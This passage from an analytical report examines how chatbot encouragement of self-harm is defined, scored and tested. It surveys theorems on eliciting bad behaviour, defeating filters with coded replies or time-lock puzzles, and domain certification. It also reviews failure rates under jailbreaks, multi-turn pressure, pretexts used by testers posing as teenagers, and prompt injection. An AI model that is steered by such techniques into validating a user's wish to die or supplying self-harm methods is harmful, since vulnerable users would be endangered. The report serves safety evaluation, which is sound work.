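The objection succeeds against any definition based on the actual user. Under the working definition, sensible advice to a teenager who has disclosed nothing is not a failure. But the example proves less than the coalition wanted, because some diets are dangerous for any 14-year-old, and users often reveal a disorder in pieces, by mentioning a very low weight or a fear of meals. An operator also knows that some of the teenagers who ask about weight loss have eating disorders, even if it cannot tell which ones. It can choose a default answer that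 is safe for teenagers with or without a disorder, recommending regular meals and a doctor's advice instead of calorie targets. SB 1119 ties disordered eating to "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", which gives raters a firmer basis for judgment than their own opinions about dieting.

Definitions differ on whether to include fiction. Ofcom treats a story or poem like any other content, so one that glamorises suicide in a way that meets the definition counts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) excluded fiction and role-play from a related category, chatbots validating violent feelings towards others. That exclusion would be a mistake for self-harm, because a line spoken in character can still be a message to the user. The definition should allow a pupil's short story about a grieving family, but not a love scene that presents death as the way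 to be together if the user has talked about dying outside the story.

Questions about history or pharmacology are easier. A chatbot can explain how attitudes to suicide changed in ancient Rome, or why doctors limit the supply of some medicines, without making self-harm more attractive or easier. Ofcom accepts academic articles and statistics about suicide, but not a description of a method detailed enough for a reader to copy. New York's "facilitate" has no such threshold, so read literally it might cover a correct answer to a nursing student that a different reader later misused.

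Empathy is harder to judge, because a good reply and a bad one can begin with the same sentence. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) uses a clinical codebook that counts validating the user's feelings as a sign of quality. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which warm replies caused the harm, and its raters flagged one reply for validating harmful beliefs even though it also supplied two crisis lines. A reply can accept a user's feelings of exhaustion and pain, but it fails if it also accepts the conclusion that death would be a relief.

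Some replies are harmful only because of what came before. If a user describes a plan to die and asks an ordinary practical question fifty turns later, the answer may look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one response to this problem, short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. Under the British offence, a course of conduct can also count as a single act. The working definition accounts for such cases by giving the rater everything the system could draw on, but many tests give raters much less. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, a model labelled each message after seeing at most four earlier turns. The researchers found that their results held with up to sixteen, still too few to include a disclosure fifty turns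 back.

### From a definition to a score

Test designers break the definition into questions that a rater can answer from a transcript. Several people then independently score the same sample of replies. If they agree often enough, a language model, called a model grader or judge, usually scores the remaining thousands of replies, with the same questions as its instructions.

VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark from the mental-health company Spring Health, has a rubric with five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of an AI. Raters answer 30 items and rate each dimension by the worst behaviour they find, up to "High Potential for Harm". *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the rubric on 90 simulated conversations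 of at most 20 turns between chatbots and models playing users. Three clinicians rated each conversation.

Much of what the rubric counts as potentially harmful is omission. In half of the 90 conversations, a GPT-4o grader gave the worst rating for failing to ask about suicidal thoughts or current safety. It gave that rating for sharing information about methods in only two. The rubric is suited to measuring good crisis care, but its scores do not show how often a model encourages self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does not isolate encouragement either. It counts replies that do not "fully comply with desired behavior", which can include a kind reply that falls short in some other way.

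Raters can agree by luck, especially when failures are rare, so researchers often correct for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Suppose that two raters each flag ten replies out of a hundred, but only five of them are the same. They agree on 90 replies, which sounds excellent. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is only 0.44.

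OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, without correcting for chance. Bentley and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Alpha corrects for chance and allows for more than two raters, so this figure indicates considerably better agreement than OpenAI's. The three clinicians were still unanimous on only about 75 per cent of the ratings, and when two of them differed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". All the raters worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric beforehand, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

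Raters tend to agree more on concrete questions. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation*, agreement was 0.82 on whether a reply named a specific resource, such as a hotline, and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the danger. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, narrower questions in a branching order helped to bring agreement between experts and model graders to at least 0.77. Researchers can also drop what they cannot measure well. For example, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) analyses only behaviours on which a model grader and a human coder reached a kappa above 0.60. An operator with a legal duty to prevent "encouraging" cannot drop it, even if raters disagree on what the word means.

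Model graders make errors in both directions. Bentley and colleagues found agreement of 0.81 (alpha) between the GPT-4o grader and the clinicians' consensus, but the four graders they tried missed 15 to 23 per cent of the ratings that the consensus placed in the worst category. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* found false positives in a small check on real chat logs. Human raters confirmed three of ten messages that the grader had flagged as facilitating self-harm, five of ten flagged as validating feelings about self-harm, and seven of ten flagged as discouraging it. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that facilitation, for which New York has a separate verb, may be especially hard for a machine to recognise.

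The number of replies that count as encouraging self-harm depends on the definition. Suppose testers collect 1,000 replies to distressed teenagers and sort each by its most serious fault. The narrow definition would include only replies that urge or endorse self-harm, while the broad one would include every kind of harmful reply.

| Most serious fault (invented figures) | Replies | Narrow | Working | Broad |
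|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges self-harm | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endorses self-harm | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validates a wish to die | 14 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Facilitates after signs of risk | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discourages help-seeking | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Fails to intervene | 70 | No | No | Yes |
| None | 900 | No | No | No |
| **Failure rate** | | **0.5%** | **2.5%** | **10%** |

All three columns describe the same chatbot, so an operator could advertise the first figure and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the last, and both would be accurate.

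The grader adds its own error. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the 25 failures under the working definition and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 975 replies. It will report about 40 failures, or 4 per cent, and half of them will be mistakes. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the same grader would flag 80 of the 100 real failures in a million replies, along with about 20,000 replies that were not failures. People would have to read all the flagged replies to find the real failures, and they would still miss the other 20.

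## Whether incapability can be true of a language model

While AB 1064 was awaiting the governor's decision, *California's Chatbot Law is a Technical Fantasy* (Loesel, 2025) argued that no chatbot could be incapable of giving a prohibited reply. Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, wrote that the bill demanded certainty from a technology that is "by its very nature, probabilistic", and that a determined user can almost always steer a model towards such a reply. The argument from probability is weak, but the argument about what users can type is much stronger, and computer scientists have proved versions of it as theorems.

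### The argument from probability

The argument from probability has four premises:

1. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero.
2. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible reply also has a probability above zero.
3. Some possible replies encourage self-harm.
4. A system is capable of anything that it has a probability above zero of doing.

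If all four premises are true, every language model is capable of encouraging self-harm. The third is beyond dispute, and the second follows from the first. The fourth fits the literal meaning of "capable", but it makes the conclusion almost uninformative. A program that typed random letters would also be capable of encouraging self-harm in this sense, because it would eventually type a harmful sentence.

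The argument also applies equally to chatbots with very different failure rates. Suppose one chatbot fails in one reply out of ten and another in one out of 10^30. If the safer chatbot gave a trillion replies a day for a thousand years, the chance of even one failure would be less than one in a trillion. AB 1064 covered only chatbots that were *foreseeably* capable of harm, and no operator could foresee a failure that unlikely.

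Researchers can study the probability of a harmful reply, at least for one prompt at a time. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, developed an algorithm that explores the tree of possible replies, prioritizing branches that the model's internal features indicate are more likely to turn harmful. It can compute a provable lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, even when that probability is extremely small. A bound above zero proves that the model can fail on that prompt, but no lower bound can prove that it is incapable of failing.

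Research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, offers a close parallel. Theorists had proved that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and Tian, 2025) proves that enough good training data can nevertheless make hallucinations negligibly rare. The two results are compatible because the older one counts inputs in an infinite set, however unusual they are, while the newer one depends on how probable the inputs are. The newer proof shows that a failure can be both inevitable and negligible, but it is about factual errors, so it doesn't establish that encouragement of self-harm could become as rare.

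The first premise is false for many chatbots because their software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one at random. In the earlier three-token example, keeping only the two most likely tokens would raise their probabilities to 73 and 27 per cent and cut the third token's from 3.5 per cent to zero. If the software always picks the most likely token, it can give only one reply to each input, so every other reply has a probability of zero.

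That zero holds for only one input. Any other input changes the scores, and a token the software discarded before may now be the most likely. To show that a chatbot is incapable of a failure, an operator would have to consider every input a user could give it.

### Inputs that bring out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some input will bring out any bad behaviour that safety training has reduced but not removed. They assume that every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They also treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

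P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the user types anything. The idea is that a model learns from both kind and cruel text and can continue in the manner of either. Safety training makes α small.

Two further assumptions concern the ill-behaved part. First, its sentences must have an average score of at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before them. Second, it must be distinguishable from the well-behaved part. When it writes a passage, each new sentence must be more probable under it than under the well-behaved part, and the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities must exceed β on average.

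The theorem then guarantees an input that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof relies on earlier text changing the probabilities of later text. After a passage that the ill-behaved part of the model would be much more likely to write than the rest of the model would, that part has more weight in the next sentence. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, which is 148 if β is 5.

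Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models, on behaviours such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. If β is 5, ε is 0.1 and the ill-behaved part has a weight of one in a billion, five sentences are enough to bring out the behaviour. If better safety training cuts that weight a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, two more sentences are enough for an attacker. In an experiment, a Llama 2 chat model began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, about as the formula predicted.

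Discarding unlikely tokens doesn't protect against such an input, because the input makes bad replies likely. Some other measures help a little. If the operator adds system instructions that favour good behaviour, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to their length. Earlier refusals also stay in the input and strengthen the well-behaved part. If the software generates 100 replies and shows only the best, the attacker needs about one more sentence when β is 5.

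The theorem covers only a model on its own, not a system that lets a classifier end the conversation or that accepts only inputs shorter than the formula requires. Its most doubtful assumption is that the ill-behaved part of the model stays bad whatever comes before, even a plea for help or a change of subject. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so the researchers trained a separate model as a stand-in. The theorem also fails if α is exactly zero, but nobody knows how to verify that for a model trained on the open internet.

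The formula also doesn't give the share of ordinary conversations that contain such an input. A girl who wants help with algebra will not write one by accident. A long, dark role-play might come closer to producing one, because the chatbot's own lines become input for its next reply, but only tests could establish how often this happens. The theorem is good evidence that a bare model is capable of harm under some input, but much weaker evidence about what children will foreseeably encounter.

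*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) reaches an even broader conclusion with fewer assumptions. It proves that the transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, is almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output can be produced by some input, however its developers train it. The main reason is that each layer adds a correction of limited size to its input, so for any desired output, some input offsets the correction. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by finding an input that yielded a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained.

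A transformer works on long lists of numbers, and the proof assumes that an attacker can choose any numbers as input. A chatbot user can choose only tokens, each of which the software converts into one fixed list. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their theorems therefore do not directly apply to typed prompts. The result matters for models that anyone can download and modify, but hardly at all for a teenager using an app.

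### What filters cannot do

Several theorems also limit what filters can do, which matters because an operator might answer Wolf and colleagues by saying that filters will catch whatever the model lets through. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some specified way. Since language models can write programs, no filter can recognise every harmful program they might write. The researchers concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also has little to do with self-harm, because a message of encouragement is not a program.

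Their second argument applies to replies of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a private code, and a harmful message in code counts as harmful if the user can decode it. Any harmless-looking reply stands for a harmful one under some code, so a filter that sees only the reply and does not know the code must block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code accurately. It doesn't hold for a filter that also examines what the user typed, as a chatbot's filters can.

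A coded reply is an unlikely way to encourage a child to self-harm, since the child would have to request it and decode it. The argument is more relevant to facilitation, where a determined user may want information that the operator withholds. Glukhov and colleagues add that such a user could piece together forbidden information from several harmless answers, which no filter that checks each reply separately can prevent.

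Amer, Kinczel and Long prove a more general theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026). They show that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

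An operator could still meet an incapability standard with a filter that blocks everything, because the standard does not require the chatbot to produce harmless replies. The theorem rules out only a filter that blocks every harmful text and passes every harmless one, so a filter that meets the standard must also block some harmless text.

In principle, a filter could block every forbidden reply while blocking few harmless ones. If a chatbot's replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists mathematically. Amer and colleagues also show that, for any pattern of use, one could list enough common replies to cover, for example, 99.9 per cent of what the model produces. A filter that passed only the harmless replies on the list would never let a forbidden reply through, and would block a harmless one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But someone would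 have to sort an astronomically long list correctly. Amer and colleagues also treat a rule as a fixed set of forbidden texts, although words that are kind in one conversation can be dangerous in another. They warn that their result on harmful instructions "is not a theorem about persuasion".

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve, and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and comply with the request. The filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one, assuming that such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Operators usually want filters to run faster than the model, so this difference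 in speed is realistic.

The theorem shows that there are models no fast filter can protect, but it does not show that ChatGPT or Character.AI is one of them. The proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them, and the paper admits that this behaviour is contrived. It argues, however, that cryptographers have often dismissed artificial weaknesses too soon, and cites a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain in which thieves used an apparently far-fetched flaw to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason for security engineers to take the result seriously, but the case of a child who never intends to attack the system is different.

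Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful replies can escape every efficient output filter, even one with more computing power than the model. The harm in their proof is again hidden behind a puzzle that no such filter can solve in time. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A reply can encourage a teenager to self-harm only if the teenager understands it, so its meaning can't be hidden behind an unsolvable puzzle. Recognising encouragement may still be hard, as the disagreements among clinicians show, but better classifiers and more context can reduce that difficulty, unlike the difficulty of a cryptographic puzzle.

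Verifying a particular filter, as engineers sometimes do with aircraft software, requires an exact description of what the filter must catch. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that "harmful behavior" has no natural description in terms of words. They instead took the numbers that a classifier computes internally for known harmful prompts, drew a boundary around them, and checked whether the classifier would flag everything inside. All three toxic-language classifiers they trained failed to flag parts of the enclosed region, despite good scores in ordinary tests. Those parts need not match any sentence that a person could type, so the finding proves that the classifiers lack a guarantee but does not prove that users will get past them.

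### Systems that could meet the standard

Some chatbots are incapable of encouraging self-harm in the plain sense of the word. The simplest offers a menu of questions with a fixed answer to each. If it has 300 answers, a clinician can read them all in an afternoon, and no input can produce a different one because the program cannot compose new text.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which users can type anything, but the language model only selects the most suitable reply from an approved list and cannot write its own. The replies may have blanks for details such as a date. The operator has to control what can fill these blanks, because a blank that repeats the user's own words could complete a harmful sentence.

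Approving each reply on its own is not quite enough, because a reply like "Yes, I think you're right" is harmless when a user has worked out a sum but terrible when the user has confessed despair. Nobody can check every conversation either. With 200 approved replies, a conversation in which the chatbot replies ten times has about 10^23 possible sequences of replies, even before counting what the user types. The operator therefore has to approve only replies that would be safe after any message. That excludes most short expressions of agreement, along with much of what makes a conversation feel natural.

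The approved-list chatbot could still be a companion under AB 1064. It could remember that a boy has an exam on Friday, ask him on Saturday how he feels about it, and continue a simple conversation about his answer. It was therefore logically possible to meet the bill's condition. But such a chatbot could not explain an unfamiliar poem, correct an essay or discuss anything its authors had not anticipated, and few people would call it a general chatbot.

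Between the fixed list and the general model lies domain certification, which Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, developed for chatbots with a narrow purpose. Their method, called VALID, combines a capable general model with a small "guide" model that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The general model proposes a reply. The software compares the probability that each model gives to it, and rejects the reply if the guide finds it too improbable. After T rejections the system declines to answer. For every reply y and every prompt x, this guarantees that

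P(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where N is the length of the reply in tokens, k sets how strict the comparison is, and G(y) is the guide's probability for the reply. The proof is short. The software accepts y only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so a single attempt cannot produce it more often than that, and T attempts can multiply the chance by at most T. The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide never sees it. No jailbreak can therefore raise the limit, including one that nobody has invented yet.

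Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using general-knowledge questions and answers as the off-topic material. When they limited the probability of each off-topic reply in their test set to one in 100,000, the system rejected about 15 per cent of proper medical answers. On a medical benchmark, the general model alone scored 73.4 per cent, while the certified system scored 66.7 per cent at that limit and 47.7 per cent at a limit of one in ten billion.

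The guarantee is weak because it limits the probability of each exact reply separately, and a harmful message can have a vast number of paraphrases. If a trillion paraphrases each had a limit of one in ten billion, the limits would add up to 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits for all forbidden replies, so they certify the worst case in a finite sample.

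The guide also judges replies without their context. For example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax returns, and give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. One proposed fix is to train the general model to repeat the subject in its answer. A more basic problem is that a small guide often cannot distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. The method can keep an algebra tutor away from the subject of suicide, but it offers little to a health adviser or companion chatbot, which must be able to discuss despair well.

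Operators can give firmer guarantees about actions than about words. Amer and colleagues prove that software can enforce a ban on specified actions perfectly if it observes every action and can stop it in time. For example, an operator could guarantee that a companion never sends a child a notification at night. This doesn't work for encouragement, because the harm is in the meaning of a message, which the software would again have to judge before delivering it.

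### Which kinds of incapability are possible

On the strictest reading, a chatbot is incapable of encouraging self-harm only if no input could ever make it do so. A fixed menu or a carefully written list meets this standard, but a general chatbot that samples from all tokens without a filter does not. The theorems do not settle whether a general chatbot meets it if the chatbot always picks the most likely token and has good filters. Such a chatbot might never fail, but an operator could not honestly certify that it was incapable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, too many for anyone to check, and researchers keep finding ways to get past the safeguards of real systems.

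A court might have read the word "foreseeably" as limiting the standard to predictable use by children. That limit would exclude the cryptographic puzzles and most of the contrived inputs, but no one could prove that a general chatbot will never encourage self-harm even in predictable use, because ordinary conversations are also too numerous and varied to check. An operator can get closer to proof by limiting the chatbot to fewer subjects, but some acceptable answers will then be wrongly rejected.

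None of the theorems rules out a standard that allows a very small probability of failure under predictable use, and such a standard would let the chatbot keep nearly all its functions. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules in this form, with a tolerated error rate, a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. However, meeting such a standard would not amount to incapability in the ordinary sense.

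Researchers have begun to build certificates of this kind for general models. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a method that computes a high-confidence upper limit on the risk of unsafe output for a given configuration of the system. A fixed guardrail model scores the replies and so determines which ones count as unsafe. If it fails to detect some way of validating a wish to die, the certified limit does not account for that risk.

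## How often current systems fail in tests

Nobody has proved a limit on how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini encourages self-harm, so the evidence comes from tests. Published failure rates range from almost zero to more than half of all replies, sometimes for versions of the same model. Newer models mostly do better than older ones. But the rates depend so heavily on the prompts, the length of the conversations and how persistent the testers are that a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

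### Single messages

In the simplest kind of test, researchers send a chatbot one message and score the reply. McBain and colleagues (2025), in a study led by the RAND research institute, used 30 questions about suicide that 13 clinicians had sorted by risk. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. None of the three directly answered any question in the highest risk group. In the next group down, ChatGPT answered directly 78 per cent of the time, Claude 69 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent. A direct answer can be harmless, so these are not failure rates, but they suggest that the chatbots recognised the most dangerous questions much better than the slightly less dangerous ones.

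OpenAI published larger tests in October 2025, after updating GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. An automated grader scored replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share that fully met OpenAI's standard rose from 77 to 91 per cent with the update, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. On conversations involving psychosis or mania, the share rose from 27 to 92 per cent. OpenAI also reported that clinicians who reviewed 677 replies to difficult mental-health conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

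OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* measures the same update more narrowly. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.) It counts a reply as a failure only if it contains something that company policy forbids, so a reply that is safe but clumsy passes. In hard cases where users express an intention to harm themselves, the pass rate rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent, which means the updated model still gave a forbidden reply in about one case out of 15.

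Later updates did not always improve the results. In the next card, OpenAI compared the October version of GPT-5 Instant, which answers without reasoning at length first, with its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. The mental health score fell from 94.4 to 88.3 per cent, so the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent. It then fell to 0.5 per cent with GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's self-harm scores changed less. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the score for the Instant version rose from 92.5 to 93.8 per cent, and the score for the version that reasons before answering rose from 93.7 to 96.3 per cent.

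Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports lower failure rates for single messages. Its tests leave out the system instructions that its app adds. In its December 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of messages that showed a clear risk, compared with 97.2 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. The system card for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely fixed by rewriting the app's instructions. Operators running the same models with their own instructions would not have received that fix automatically.

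OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds a test of conversations in which the danger is apparent only when the messages are read together. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on this test, and at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of OpenAI's other safety tests.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) found that every model they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, and that the models often relied on formulaic replies. Developers have had less reason to notice this weakness because most tests have used emergencies, as OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges. It presents a new set of tests, written with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts, that also covers everyday conversations.

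### Long conversations

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. This is good evidence that the problem was real, since OpenAI could see the conversations and had nothing to gain from the admission, but it does not measure how often the safeguards failed.

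Two months later OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations that it had selected because they were likely to go wrong. This estimate doesn't measure how much of the remaining failure rate comes from length, because models also fail in hard conversations that are short.

Anthropic's results seem to show a steep decline. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages but in only 86 per cent of simulated conversations. For a smaller model, Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7 and 78 per cent. However, a conversation contains many replies, and one bad reply may be enough to fail it. If each reply independently has a 98.6 per cent chance of being good, the chance that all n replies are good is

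0.986^n

which falls to 86 per cent after about 11 replies. A model whose safeguards never weakened at all could therefore produce both of Opus 4.5's scores. The two tests also used different material, so nobody can tell from these figures alone whether the eleventh reply was any worse than the first.

A clean test of whether a model's responses get worse over a long conversation would give it the same message early in one conversation and late in another. Anthropic ran a test closer to this, in which newer models continued real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations with the company, and older Claude models had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Opus 4.1 36 per cent. A bad start is hard to correct because the earlier replies are part of the model's input. The conversations were troubled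 to begin with, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, but it does show that a model with an excellent score on single messages can fail often when it continues a conversation that has gone badly.

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the failure rate fell from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent on single messages and from 44 to 14 per cent in whole conversations. Single-message tests had become too easy to show most of the difference between the two models.

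OpenAI has since adopted tests in which another model plays the user and adapts to each reply. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm in these tests. The score is the share of the chatbot's replies that comply with policy, so it doesn't measure how many users would encounter a failure. If 99 per cent of replies comply in a test of 100 conversations with 20 replies each, the 20 that don't could all be in one conversation or in 20 different ones. The share of conversations with a failure could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent.

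Anthropic's progress on long conversations may be slowing. Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well over several turns as the previous model, Opus 4.8, but Anthropic judged its replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Extra detail is a particular concern when an accurate, full answer could help a user at risk to self-harm.

### Tests that imitate teenagers

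Advocacy groups have reported the highest failure rates. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the chatbot refused, a brief innocent pretext often changed its answer. The researchers then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly to the underlying model through OpenAI's developer interface (API). They judged 53 per cent of the 1,200 replies harmful.

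The researchers got the 53 per cent figure from prompts they wrote to test whether ChatGPT would supply harmful material. Hardly any of a real 13-year-old's messages are of that kind, so the figure does not mean that half of what ChatGPT tells teenagers is harmful. Repeating 60 prompts 20 times also gives much less information than 1,200 different prompts would, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer once will often get one again. The API has no teenage accounts, so this larger test left out any protection ChatGPT gave to users it identified as children. The smaller test with invented teenagers is better evidence about the product, and it showed that a child could get harmful answers without any special skill.

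*The Illusion of AI Safety*, a second report by the group, found harmful content in 63 of GPT-5's replies to 120 prompts and in 52 of GPT-4o's replies to the same prompts. In October 2025, the month it was published, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. OpenAI tested a version it had just retrained for conversations with people in distress, and its clinicians judged how well the model treated them, whereas the campaigners tested whether it would provide harmful content on request. A model could improve on one test and get worse on the other. The difference of 11 replies out of 120 could also be partly due to chance.

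Common Sense Media, which sponsored California's vetoed bill, gives products a risk rating instead of a failure rate. In November 2025 it and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab reported on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots handled single explicit prompts fairly well, but in longer conversations that resembled real teenage use they missed warning signs spread across several messages. A year later the group tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, found failures in five key areas and called it an "unacceptable risk" (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

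Five weeks before that verdict, OpenAI published its own results for users under 18. The company tested GPT-6 Astra with its teenage protections on, using some of the hardest examples from real use, and found that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI compared a new model with an old one, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was good enough for a child.

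### Deliberate pressure

People who try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards usually succeed if they have enough time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for many different forbidden requests. Finding one now takes more effort, however. For requests about biological weapons, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

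Those hours are a poor guide to the strength of self-harm safeguards. Developers have put exceptional effort into blocking help with biological weapons, and the institute's experts are far more skilled than most teenagers. Jailbreak tests also usually measure whether a model will release forbidden information, so they are more relevant to facilitation than to a chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a desperate user.

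Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* shows how much a model's failure rate can depend on the way harmful requests are made. Promptfoo sells software for such tests, and used it to test GPT-5.2 in 43 categories of risk, including self-harm. When the software made harmful requests in plain words, 9 out of 210 attempts succeeded, or 4.3 per cent. When it disguised each request in a single message, 122 out of 200 succeeded, or 61 per cent. When it persisted over several messages, 161 out of 205 succeeded, or 78.5 per cent, about 18 times the rate for plain requests. The run took about half an hour, and the first serious failure appeared within five minutes. Promptfoo has a commercial interest in alarming results, and the rates combine all 43 categories, so the rate for self-harm could be higher or lower.

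OpenAI tests its models against attackers that adapt over several turns. A model passes only if it withstands every one of a stated number of attempts, which is a sensible standard because a user who fails can try again. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, though it was tested without the classifiers and other safeguards used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also used a fixed set of attacks, which covered biology, violence and cybersecurity but not self-harm.

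An attack success rate is almost meaningless without the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran a test of prompt injection, in which text hidden in something like a web page gives an AI system malicious instructions. The rates therefore do not apply to self-harm. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 27 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 per cent, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 45 per cent of the time. The true figure for 100 attempts is probably lower, because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

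No general chatbot has a published record of resisting every attack. OpenAI describes Astra as its most robust model so far, but some attacks on it still worked.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The results for three models illustrate the difficulty.

| Model | Material | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Single messages with clear signs of risk | An inappropriate reply | 1.4% |
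| Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated conversations | An inappropriate response during the conversation | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Real conversations begun by older models | An inappropriate continuation | 30% |
| GPT-5, updated | Difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | Anything short of OpenAI's full standard | 9% |
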